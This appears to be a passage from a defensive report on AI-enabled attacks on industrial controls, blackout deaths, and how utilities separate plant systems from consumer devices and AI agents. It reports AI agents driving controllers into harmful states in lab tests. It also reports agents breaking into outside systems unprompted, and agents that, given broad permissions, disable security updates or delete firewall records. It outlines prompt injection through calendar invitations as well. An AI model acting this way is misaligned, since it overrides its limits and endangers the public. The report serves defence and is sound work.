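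These gaps were in programs the researchers wrote for the tests, and a real plant's protections might be tighter. More important, each test involved a single controller, with no independent safety system to shut the process down. Zhou and colleagues also did not study equipment damage or how human operators would respond, so thirty seconds at a harmful level is a technical achievement but does not show that an accident would follow.

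### How much protection plants get from being different

Plants use equipment from many manufacturers and eras, and engineers often adapt it to a particular site. Alspach (2026) notes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that this variety has discouraged attackers because each new target takes expertise and effort. GovAI cites the same variety in arguing that coordinating attacks on many sites would be difficult.

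In *PLCBench*, the variety of controllers stopped weaker models but not the strongest. Almost every run read data from two of the four controllers, but only 12 of 60 did so on the other two, where three of the five AI models never succeeded. GPT 5.5 caused the harmful state at least once on every combination of controller and process, though it succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of the 16. When one common interface replaced the four controllers, all 60 runs reached a value that affected the process. The unfamiliar equipment had been slowing the agents, and a more capable agent or a little documentation could remove much of the delay.

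The security company Frenos tested a related skill, planning an attack from information about a target. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that ten models made 2,520 attempts to construct complete plans. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, while three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check which developers' models are most capable. The models only wrote plans, and a plan that looks complete may fail against the real equipment.

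In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* on research in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities and other industries use. Helping a person plan an attack requires less of a model than carrying one out alone, but it still matters because a person who has never worked in a water plant can ask the model what an engineer would know.

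Sceptics reasonably object to all of these results that an AI model may lack local knowledge of a plant. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, an article by the security company Insane Cyber, relays the view that a model has "no eyes, no ears, and no hands inside the plant". It may have no information about a valve that sticks, a sensor that staff have bypassed, or a reading that looks wrong but is normal at that site. The laboratory tests could not reproduce years of this history. However, the lack of local knowledge protects a plant only from an attacker who needs a precise result. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack might disrupt an essential service.

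The same sensitivity makes accidents possible. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during tests without anyone telling them to. If an agent like that entered a plant's network and began probing devices to identify them, it could interrupt production without planning to. This is hypothetical, but it would require much less skill than the attacks in *PLCBench*.

Restricted access to the most capable models is another limit. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which ranks models by their ability to carry out attacks, finds that every leading US provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks. Some models refuse, and some providers screen requests or require special authorisation. These restrictions do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the Frenos tests, the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36% of its planning attempts, more than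 some frontier models, while the best American one succeeded in 5%.

### Attacks on real plants

Outside laboratories, some attackers have caused physical disruption and others have used AI against industrial targets. The published evidence does not yet clearly show attackers using AI to cause such disruption.

| Case | Physical effect | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government bodies, reported in May 2026 | None known; no evidence that the intruder reached industrial controls | Commercial AI, mostly Claude, mapped networks and picked out a water-sector system |
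| US water utilities, 2026 | Loss of pressure and flooding | Not established |
| British gas-turbine plant, 2026 | Shut down for four days | Not established |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 advisory | None described; the agencies reported reconnaissance | Attackers used AI to write attack scripts |

The clearest official evidence that attackers already use AI against industrial controls is a US warning about Siemens controllers. On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were targeting Siemens S7 controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies' view that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools. The agencies said the attackers were probably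 exploring targets in preparation for later disruption. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, called this the first half of an attack and said the second half takes little effort once the first is done.

Proctor's second claim is more doubtful. In *PLCBench*, many agents failed at the second half. But the easiest of the four controllers for the agents was a Siemens S7 model. Agents read data from it in all 60 runs, and GPT 5.5 held the harmful state in all 12 of its attempts. Proctor may be close to right about that kind of controller with no independent safety system.

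The British shutdown had no effect on the country's wider power supply, but the attacks on US water systems affected the public more directly. Dozens of utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, according to Greig, and Pogorelec counts at least seven states in which attackers disrupted service. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some towns attackers changed the water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The physical effects in both countries were local, and operators could reverse them.

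The AI-generated scripts and the flooding involved similar controllers and date from the same months. US officials have said that the scripts target a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks. This does not show that the scripts caused any of the disruption, and the advisory did not name the group behind the scripts. Experts told Sabin that AI has not fundamentally changed how attackers break in. AI saves them from having to buy the equipment or study its manuals, so more people can exploit weaknesses that plants already had.

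In December 2025, attackers also struck wind, solar and heat plants in Poland. Zhou and colleagues briefly cite a report by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, on destructive activity involving both office systems and industrial devices. They do not discuss whether the attackers used AI or how the attack affected power or heat supplies. The case is still relevant to the sceptics' first point, because an attacker can destroy a control device without understanding the process it controls. The immediate result may be less dramatic than an overflowing tank, since a turbine can sometimes keep running without its remote connection, but the owner may have to replace equipment at many sites.

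### Home devices, laptops and contractors

The attackers in the Siemens campaign used internet scanning services to find controllers that were directly reachable online, so they did not need to go through anyone's smart home. According to Proctor, who drew on the advisory, many owners did not know that their controllers were exposed, because an outside supplier had set up the connection. It is less clear how attackers got into other plants. As of August, the devices that the attackers had reached at the British plant had not been publicly identified.

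An intruder who hijacked a speaker or heater on the same home network as an engineer's work laptop would still lack the laptop's passwords and its connection to the plant. The intruder would have to break into the laptop and then use the engineer's access. Attacking the laptop directly, for example by email, would usually be easier. The home device might help the intruder stay hidden or return later, since few people check a heater for signs of intrusion.

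Remote access by employees and suppliers is therefore a more important link than the devices around them. Dispel, which sells secure remote access for industry, cites a figure from the training organisation SANS that half of industrial incidents begin with unauthorised external access. Dispel benefits from a high number, and the category is broad, but the figure is consistent with the Siemens advisory. Dispel also cites an Iranian campaign in which attackers logged in with valid credentials and made their activity look like normal work. A contractor who maintains pumps for 20 towns may have a working login for all of them, so one stolen laptop could give an attacker access to every town's pumps.

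Shared accounts could make the path from the home to the plant much shorter. If an engineer's AI assistant has permission to use both household and plant tools, an attacker could try to reach the plant by planting text in a calendar invitation, without breaking into the heater, the home network or the laptop. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated the first part of this path in a flat. Whether an agent could complete the rest depends mainly on what the engineers allow it to do at the plant and how the plant separates its controls from other systems.

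## What equipment and people stand to lose

Home appliances and power stations both have devices that shut them off before they overheat or break, so a dangerous fault usually interrupts service instead. But an interruption can also kill people, depending mostly on how long it lasts and how hot or cold it is outside.

### Hazards inside the home

A water heater has a mechanical cut-out that typically disconnects the power at roughly 80 °C and a mechanical relief valve that opens before the tank can burst. Neither prevents scalds, because water at 60 °C, an ordinary setting on many heaters, can badly burn an adult in about five seconds. A mixing valve prevents scalds by adding cold water before the tap, but many homes lack one. An agent that raised a tank from 50 °C to 65 °C could therefore injure a child without triggering the cut-out.

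Portable heaters usually switch off if they overheat or tip over, but this may not prevent a fire if a curtain hangs too close. Starting one remotely is especially risky because there may be no one there to notice the fire.

Cut-outs protect against too much heat, but few devices protect people from too little. Many thermostats turn the heating back on at around 5 °C to stop pipes from freezing, which is far too cold for a frail person. This formula gives a rough estimate of how fast a home cools:

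Indoor temperature = To + (Ti − To) × e^(−t/τ)

Ti is the starting temperature indoors, To is the temperature outdoors, and t is the number of hours without heating. After τ hours, the indoor temperature has fallen by about 63% of the difference between Ti and To. If it starts at 20 °C indoors and stays at −5 °C outdoors, a draughty home with a τ of 20 hours cools to about 9 °C after 12 hours and is below freezing after 42. A well-insulated home with a τ of 60 hours is still above 15 °C after 12 hours and at about 7 °C after 42. These values of τ are illustrative, and the formula ignores warmth from sunlight and the people inside.

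If an assistant turns off a home's heating, the home cools as fast as it would in a grid failure, but a resident who notices can turn the heating back on.

Most motorised door locks have an inside knob that works by hand, so a jammed lock is more likely to keep a carer or ambulance crew out than to trap someone. An unlocked door helps only a burglar who is nearby, but it could endanger a person with dementia who might wander outside in winter.

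### How relays protect grid equipment

If a steam turbine runs too long at the wrong speed, its blades can vibrate until they crack. High voltage can break down insulation, and a generator that reconnects out of step with the grid can twist its shaft. Relays disconnect the machine before these conditions last long enough to do serious damage. Disconnection can deepen a blackout, as it did in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but it preserves the equipment that operators need to restore supply. They could not have reconnected both countries within 16 hours if the blackout had wrecked many generators and transformers.

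Overloaded transformers usually wear out gradually before they fail. A common engineering rule is that a transformer's paper insulation ages twice as fast for every 6 °C above its design temperature. An hour at 24 °C above that temperature uses up 16 hours of the insulation's life. Car chargers that all start at 00:30 could wear down a street's transformer for years before it fails, although a severe overload would blow its fuse much sooner.

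Equipment is in more danger when its protection fails. Slides from Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) describe how interference with a generator's protective relay or control signal damaged its bearings, bushings and coupling and left it unable to supply power. Hijacked heaters cannot interfere with a relay this way, because an attacker would need access to the plant's own controls.

### Replacing a large transformer

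Manufacturers build only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to ARPA-E (2026), the US government's energy research agency, so a spare from one substation may not fit another. The largest units weigh about 400 tons, which makes them hard to move, and few American companies make them.

Estimates of the wait for a new transformer vary because they cover different sizes and dates. In *Mind the gap*, Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine USA reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. MRO, a regional reliability organisation, says the wait for large substation transformers rose from one or two years before 2020 to more than five years in 2024.

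The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of one transformer, and utilities share some spares, so a wait of several years for a replacement does not mean a blackout of several years. The danger is losing several transformers in the same area, because operators may then have to ration power there until replacements arrive.

### How an outage reaches other services

Small mobile phone sites in Spain began to fail within 30 minutes of the April 2025 blackout, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*. Larger sites failed when their batteries ran out after four to six hours. At the worst point, more than half of users in some regions had no signal. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) found that one operator in Portugal with strong backup power limited its losses while service on another network collapsed, which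 suggests that preparation matters.

Spain's government has since drafted a rule that would require operators to keep mobile service running for 75% of the population for four hours during a blackout, according to Ara. The 2025 blackout lasted about ten hours, more than twice as long.

| Service | How long backup usually lasts |
|---|---|
| Small mobile phone sites | As little as 30 minutes |
| Larger mobile phone sites | 4–6 hours |
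| British broadband street cabinets | About 4 hours, under regulator's guidance |
| Britain's core telecoms sites | At least 5 days, under the same guidance |
| Home oxygen equipment | A few hours, if there is a battery or spare cylinder |
| Hospital generators | Typically one to several days, longer with fuel deliveries |

The British figures come from guidance that the telecoms regulator Ofcom issued in June, as Comms Council UK (2026) describes it. By these figures, the centre of a phone network could run for days after the equipment that connects customers had stopped.

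Tall buildings can lose their water supply early in a power cut. In New York's 2003 blackout, buildings of more than six floors lost the pumps that supply drinking water, and people were stranded when lifts stopped, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Elsewhere, water already in raised tanks may last for hours. Traffic signals usually fail immediately, which causes accidents and slows ambulances.

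More than 3% of older Americans rely on electrical medical equipment such as ventilators at home, according to *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*. Dialysis patients typically need treatment three times a week, so many can get through a short outage but not one that closes their clinic for several days.

Hospitals with working generators can still become overloaded. BuzzFeed News reported that during the 2021 Texas winter storm, dialysis patients went to emergency departments because their clinics had lost power. Some hospitals were on emergency power and short of water, so they admitted patients more slowly. Ambulance crews had to wait with their patients and could not answer new calls.

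### Deaths after the Iberian blackout

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from hazards such as carbon monoxide and fire, which arise when people improvise heat, light or power. A count like this misses anyone whose death certificate lists only a heart condition, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, meaning how many more people died than normally would have.

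*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 excess deaths over the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. In Portugal, the estimate was 6, with a range from 65 fewer deaths than expected to 73 more. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, public holidays and the pandemic.

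Over the full week, Spain's estimate fell to 72 extra deaths, with a range from 202 fewer to 319 more, so it doesn't show a clear increase. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

Spain's official monitoring system gave a similar but less certain result. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of the 162 days it examined across six years, 11 others began a three-day period with a larger excess. The two studies also differ on whether people aged 65–84 or those over 85 were hit hardest. Both count the same deaths, so their similar totals don't independently confirm each other. The blackout probably caused more deaths than the official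 eight, but how many more is uncertain.

### Deaths in the Texas winter storm

In February 2021, extreme cold raised demand for electricity in Texas while power stations and gas supplies were failing. The grid's operator cut off customers to avoid losing the whole system, which came within minutes of collapse, according to KHOU. A University of Houston study cited by BuzzFeed News found that more than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* puts the number lower, at about 12 million people.

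The state's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, including by lost dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

BuzzFeed News estimated a much higher toll of 702 deaths (range 426 to 978) in the week ending 20 February alone. Its model used long-term and seasonal trends to predict deaths, and excluded those from COVID-19. Three independent experts reviewed the work. Deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 that week, but few of these deaths appeared in the state's tally at the time.

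The official count of storm deaths can miss people. In one case, an 89-year-old woman in Galveston County died after a power cut stopped her oxygen supply for about 18 hours. The medical examiner first recorded heart failure as the cause, then attributed her death to the storm after a reporter explained what had happened.

### Separating the weather from the loss of power

The state's categories do not show how many Texans would have lived if the power had stayed on. Most of the 31 deaths from dangerous roads, falls and other injuries might have happened anyway, and someone who died of cold could have been outdoors or in an unheated home. BuzzFeed News found no similar spike in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm but not the long outages. This is good evidence that the outages greatly raised the death toll, although weather and housing differed between the states.

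In *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) followed 45,439 long-term residents of Texas nursing homes, about a fifth of whom lived in homes that lost power or water during the storm. The outages were associated with a 0.13-percentage-point increase in weekly mortality relative to the trend in other homes, or about ten extra deaths a week among 8,000 residents. In homes that lost both, the increase was 0.60 points (range 0.04 to 1.16). Homes that lost only power showed no statistically significant increase.

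Downer and colleagues left out the week of the storm and the week after, so their results cover later deaths rather than people who froze during the outage. They also had no data on how long each home was without power. Still, the effect was larger where both power and water failed, which suggests that an outage is more dangerous when it also stops the water.

The effect of power loss alone is clearer in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing home residents after Hurricane Irma. Residents who lost power were roughly 25% more likely to die within seven days than those who kept it.

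Heat during a power outage seems more clearly linked to illness than to deaths. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues, 2024) compared districts around Tokyo that did and did not lose power when a typhoon struck in September 2019. Temperatures were almost the same in both groups. In the districts without power, ambulance trips for heat illness doubled and deaths rose by 11% over the first three days. However, the link between heat and deaths was no stronger where the outage was more severe, so the extra deaths may have had other causes, including the typhoon itself.

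New York's 2003 blackout happened in summer without a major storm. About 90 more people died than expected, a rise of 28%, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Possible reasons include the strain of climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

### Lloyd's scenario of 93 million people without power

*Business Blackout* (2015), an insurance scenario from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a far longer outage. The attackers spend months inside power station networks and disable safety systems before destroying the 50 generators. Protective relays stop the attack at 57% of the control rooms it reaches. Half the affected area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks, partly because companies will not reconnect undamaged generators until they know what destroyed the others.

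Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable and says it is not a prediction. It describes deaths in nursing homes, failed hospital generators and contaminated water as possible effects, but does not estimate how many people would die. The economic estimates come from a model that assumes, for example, that exports from the affected area stop completely and consumption there halves.

Some of those assumptions look more plausible now. Lloyd's expected mobile networks to last several hours on backup power, and Spain's did. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models crossed into industrial controls in minutes, although they did not have to defeat the independent safety systems that the scenario's attackers disable. But repairs could now take longer than the year Lloyd's assumed, because getting a new transformer for a power station takes well over two years.

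### Hours compared with days

Outages can be roughly compared by deaths per person-day without power. Spain's blackout affected about 49 million people for ten hours, or 20 million person-days, so 167 excess deaths works out to about 8 per million person-days. If two-thirds of Texas's 29 million people lost power for 42 hours, 702 deaths works out to about 20 per million.

In August 2019, load shedding in Britain cut power to a million customers for an hour. Assuming two or three people per customer, that is about 100,000 person-days without power. At the Spanish rate, an outage of that size would cause about one death, far too few to detect. Most backup batteries would last the hour.

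In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, 93 million people lose power for an average of 3.8 days, or about 350 million person-days. Around 3,000 people would die at the Spanish rate and 7,000 at the Texan rate. Given the uncertainty in the Spanish study alone, the lower figure could be anywhere from about 500 to 5,000. Both rates may be too low for the second week of an outage, when hospitals run short of fuel and dialysis patients have missed several treatments.

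A controlled outage can still last a long time. Texas avoided a complete grid collapse, but its operator could not reconnect everyone until enough power stations were running again. The grids in Spain and Portugal did collapse, but the spring weather was mild and most people had power again by the next morning.

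## Separating industrial controls from consumer networks and AI agents

Attackers have already disrupted American water utilities, so a water utility is a good example of how engineers separate a plant's controls from home and office networks and from AI agents.

A hypothetical water utility supplies 60,000 people with an average of 500 cubic metres of water an hour. Its storage tank is 5 metres deep and holds 2,000 cubic metres. Its duty engineer has an AI assistant at home that reads email and runs the water heater, and uses another at work to plan pumping.

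### The layered plant model

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, other US agencies and partners in six countries, matches uses of AI to each level.

| Level | In the water utility | Example uses of AI |
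|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank sensors, pumps, valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that starts the pumps | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
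| 4–5: business networks | Email, billing, the work assistant | Language models and agents for business tasks and analysis |

The engineer's home assistant is outside the model. If the network follows the model, a command from an infected office computer has to pass through several controlled points before it can reach a pump. This is less convenient for staff, who can't open live plant readings directly in a spreadsheet.

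The model fails when equipment bypasses levels. A pump supplier might fit a sensor with its own mobile connection, and CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now include AI that may need the internet to work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that an unsecured radio link may give outsiders a way in without appearing on the network diagram.

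### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant by risk as well as by function. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The utility could put its pumps in one zone and its chlorine dosing in another, although both have level 1 controllers. The dosing controller needs the water flow reading, so the conduit would carry that reading and block everything else. An intruder who took over the pumps could not send a command to change the chlorine dose.

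The standards also give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 2 is meant to withstand deliberate attacks by people with general skills and simple methods, and level 3 attacks by people who know industrial systems. AI weakens the case for level 2, because an attacker with general skills can now get much of that specialist knowledge from a model.

Dividing a network into zones limits how far an intruder can spread, but staff must first list every legitimate message, which is slow in an old plant. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published by CISA with the FBI and three US government departments, warns that an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. Staff therefore have to monitor traffic passively, and installing the tools to do this in every segment may cost too much.

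Separation between network zones most often fails because of exceptions. Someone opens a path for a weekend repair and forgets to close it, or a rule allows far more traffic than the job needs. The always-open gateway in the Booz Allen tests that Townsend reported was an approved exception of this kind.

### Remote access through a broker

The duty engineer sometimes has to check the plant from home. The riskiest common way to do this is through a private network link that puts the engineer's laptop directly on the plant's network, because anyone who controls the laptop can then try to reach every device there.

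With brokered access, the laptop connects only to a jump host, a tightly secured computer in a buffer network between the office and the plant. The engineer confirms their identity with a second factor, such as a security key. The jump host then opens the one screen the engineer needs, records the session and closes it after a set time. NCSC also recommends that all connections start from inside the plant, so that no plant device has to accept incoming connections.

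A stolen password alone is then not enough to get in, and the utility can cut off one contractor without cutting off the rest. But these checks can delay an urgent repair, so the April guidance requires emergency accounts that bypass normal controls. NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the highest-level alarm.

Brokered access does not protect against an intruder who is already on the laptop. The intruder can wait for the engineer to log in and then act through the open session, which the jump host accepts as valid. NCSC therefore advises operators to trust the computer used to manage a system at least as much as the system itself. To follow this advice, the utility would give the engineer a second laptop for plant work, with no email, web browsing or AI assistant on it.

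Shared login systems can also undo the separation. CISA and its partners report that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US links to China, steals login data from office networks. That data may also work in the plant if both use the same login system. The agencies advise operators to run separate login systems for the office and the plant, with neither accepting logins from the other.

### Gateways that only let data out

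A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at the plant end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other end, with nothing to send a signal back. The utility can use it to copy its historian into the buffer network, where office staff and software read the copy.

No command can travel into the plant through the diode, even if someone misconfigures the software at both ends. This is its main advantage over a firewall, whose rules an intruder can change or an administrator can set wrongly.

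A diode that only lets data out of the plant is awkward to use. The receiving computer can't ask for a lost reading again, so the sender has to repeat data or accept gaps. Suppliers can't send updates through the diode either, so the plant needs another way to bring them in, usually a brokered connection or a memory stick, and an attacker will look for that route. NCSC also cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of data and does not check its content. It advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and relying on software to handle whatever arrives, because this restores the two-way link the hardware was meant to prevent.

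### Physical limits and safety systems

If an intruder gets through all of these barriers, the design of the plant itself can still limit the harm. Suppose the utility doses its water with a solution that contains 120 grams of chlorine per litre. The resulting concentration is:

Chlorine (mg per litre) = dosing rate (litres per hour) × 120 / water flow (cubic metres per hour)

At the normal flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 1 mg per litre takes about 4 litres of solution an hour. If the dosing pump can deliver at most 10 litres an hour, no software command can raise the concentration above 2.4 mg per litre, which is under the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. An oversized pump delivering 100 litres an hour could raise it to 24. Choosing the smaller pump when the plant is built costs almost nothing.

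The small pump isn't enough protection when little water is flowing. At 100 cubic metres an hour, its maximum output would produce a concentration of 12 mg per litre. The utility therefore also needs a safety system with its own flow sensor, simple logic and switch on the dosing pump's power supply. If flow falls below a set value, this system stops the pump, whatever the main controller commands.

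Safety systems are expensive because they duplicate equipment and need regular testing. They also sometimes shut down a process that is working normally, and a long interruption to chlorination can make water unsafe.

The worst failure of a safety system is losing its independence from ordinary controls. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety controllers and planted malware known as Trisis in them. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left the switch in the position that allowed it. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers made a mistake. CISA and its partners list Trisis among the tools attackers have built for industrial systems. They recommend separating safety systems from ordinary controls, and note that an operator who finds an intruder on the safety network can shut down the process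 so that the loss is financial rather than physical.

### Zero trust in an old plant

The barriers described so far mostly control who can enter a part of the network. Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder is already inside, so it checks who is making each request, what they are asking for and how risky the request is. At the utility, a program could be allowed to read the tank level but not change the target, even though the same controller holds both values.

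Plants can adopt only part of this approach. The April guidance says that most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption, and that applying office security methods wholesale would be neither reasonable nor feasible. A security check that harmlessly delays an email by two seconds could disrupt a fast control loop.

CISA and its partners generally prioritize digital signatures over encryption inside the plant. A signature shows that a command came from the right computer and that nobody altered it, while the message stays readable. If someone forgets to renew a certificate, the plant can keep running. If a controller is too old to check signatures, the utility can put a newer device in front of it to check them, and replace the controller at the next major refit.

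### What agencies advise about AI in plants

The December 2025 guidance has four principles: operators should understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the second principle, operators should consider whether an established tool would do the job before they turn to AI.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because a model can invent a plausible reading or explanation. Models have improved a great deal since the guidance was published, which weakens this argument, but the agencies also cite prompt injection and the difficulty of auditing a model's reasoning. A more accurate model could still act on a planted instruction, and an engineer would still struggle to prove what it will do in a rare emergency.

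The agencies do not rule out active control by AI, but they advise operators to limit it when no human is in the loop, and warn that problems can grow before anyone notices. Where AI changes a plant's control logic, they want safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to prompt a person to intervene. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and suppliers to let operators switch AI features off.

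Human oversight depends on people who still know how to run the plant. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills and miss a danger that the AI has also missed. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate gauge or the sound of a pump. This advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because a utility usually buys AI partly to save staff time.

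All of this guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems, so operators who want to follow the guidance have few detailed industrial standards to work from.

### Advice from copied data

The work assistant can be useful without any connection to the pumps. The historian sends readings through the diode to a copy in the buffer network, and the assistant reads only the copy. If it finds that pumping two hours later would save money, it writes a recommendation for an operator. The operator compares the tank level in the recommendation with the level on the plant's own screen and, if the new schedule makes sense, enters it by hand. The controller still applies its usual limits.

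The December guidance favours having the plant push data out without giving the AI persistent access. NCSC likewise wants analytics and business systems to be able to monitor a plant but not control it.

The copied data is slightly out of date. A one-minute delay is unimportant for a tank that takes hours to empty, but it would make the data useless for controlling a pressure surge that lasts a few seconds. Copied data can also help an attacker, since detailed plant records show where an attack would do the most damage.

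The operator is the weakest point. If the assistant gives good advice 200 times in a row, the operator may stop checking it, and an intruder who controls the assistant could then get the operator to type in a harmful command. The diode can't block that command, because it enters the plant through a person. The manual step does slow the attacker to the operator's pace and give someone a chance to notice, and the controller's limits still apply.

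### Separate credentials for home and plant

An AI agent with permission to control both the engineer's water heater and the utility's pumps would bypass most of these barriers. The safest rule is to give no agent credentials for both consumer devices and plant equipment.

The rule follows from advice by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted agent to do what they could not do themselves. Because the records show a valid action by a trusted account, the misuse takes longer to detect.

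Instructions planted in a calendar invitation could make an agent that controls both home and plant tools misuse either set. If separate agents control them, the instructions can at worst cause misuse of the home tools.

Using separate agents for the home and the plant leaves fewer routes to defend. Suppose the home assistant reads four kinds of outside material, such as email and web pages, and has four tools, while the plant assistant reads two kinds and has six tools. Any kind of material might influence any tool of the agent that reads it, so there are 4 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 28 routes. A single agent that did both jobs would have 6 × 10 = 60, and 24 of the 32 extra routes would lead from home material to a plant tool.

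Within the plant, the agencies also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done, and preventing it from extending its own permissions. They suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent could classify its own risky action as routine.

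Their examples show why broad permissions are dangerous even without an intruder. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Another might install a security patch as asked but also delete the firewall's records because the request mentioned tidying them up.

Separate credentials are less convenient for the engineer, since the home assistant can't put a pump inspection in the family calendar. People will be tempted to get around the rule. For example, an engineer might paste a suspicious email into the plant assistant and ask what it means. If the engineer has left a plant session open, an agent that operates the computer's screen and keyboard can use it without plant credentials of its own, which is another reason to keep agents off the plant laptop. Separate credentials also don't protect against a flaw or outage that affects both assistants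 because they run on the same company's model.

### A simple controller that can overrule the AI

Some operators will want AI to control equipment directly, as ENEOS Materials already does with two valves. Human approval of every change would often be too slow. Engineers can instead let a complex controller run the process within set limits and have a much simpler one take over when the process nears them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the older and better-understood control rules of the 747.

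The controller that takes over from the AI has to be simple enough for engineers to verify that it will keep the process safe, whatever state the process is in at the takeover. They also have to show that the takeover happens early enough, but they don't have to prove anything about the AI.

Suppose the utility's tank must never fall below 1.5 metres. The simple controller has one rule, which is to run all the pumps when the level is low. The takeover level is:

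Takeover level = minimum level + fastest fall × time to respond

The tank has an area of 400 square metres, so at a peak demand of 800 cubic metres an hour with every pump off, the level falls by 2 metres an hour. If the simple controller takes 15 minutes to detect the problem and bring the pumps up to full output, the level falls 0.5 metres in that time, so the controller has to take over when the level is at 2 metres.

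This assumes that the pumps can at least match peak demand. If they can deliver only 600 cubic metres an hour, the level keeps falling by 0.5 metres an hour after they start. For a peak that lasts two more hours, the takeover level has to be 3 metres, which leaves the AI much less of the tank to work with and reduces the savings the utility bought it to find.

A badly chosen limit makes the design useless. The single-tank program in *PLCBench*, for example, stepped in only after the water had passed the harmful level. The simple controller also needs its own level sensor, because an attacker who can falsify the AI's readings could otherwise deceive both controllers. Engineers can check the design only against dangers they have thought of, and equipment can be damaged even when the water stays within the limit. An AI that started and stopped the pumps every minute might keep the tank level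 perfect while overheating the motors, so the utility would need a second limit on the number of starts per hour.

### Running the plant alone

When an intruder gets into a utility's network, the utility may have to disconnect its plant from outside systems. The NCSC describes three ways to do this, depending on how the plant's network is designed. A plant with few internal barriers has to cut every outside connection. One divided into well-separated zones can cut only the affected service, such as one contractor's access. A plant with a data diode may be able to isolate itself and still send readings out.

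WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the US water sector's security information centre, advises utilities to prepare in advance by mapping every connection and removing any dependence on office systems that would stop an isolated plant from working. For example, a pump controller might rely on an office server for the correct time. WaterISAC also suggests keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan, since staff may be unable to open the electronic one.

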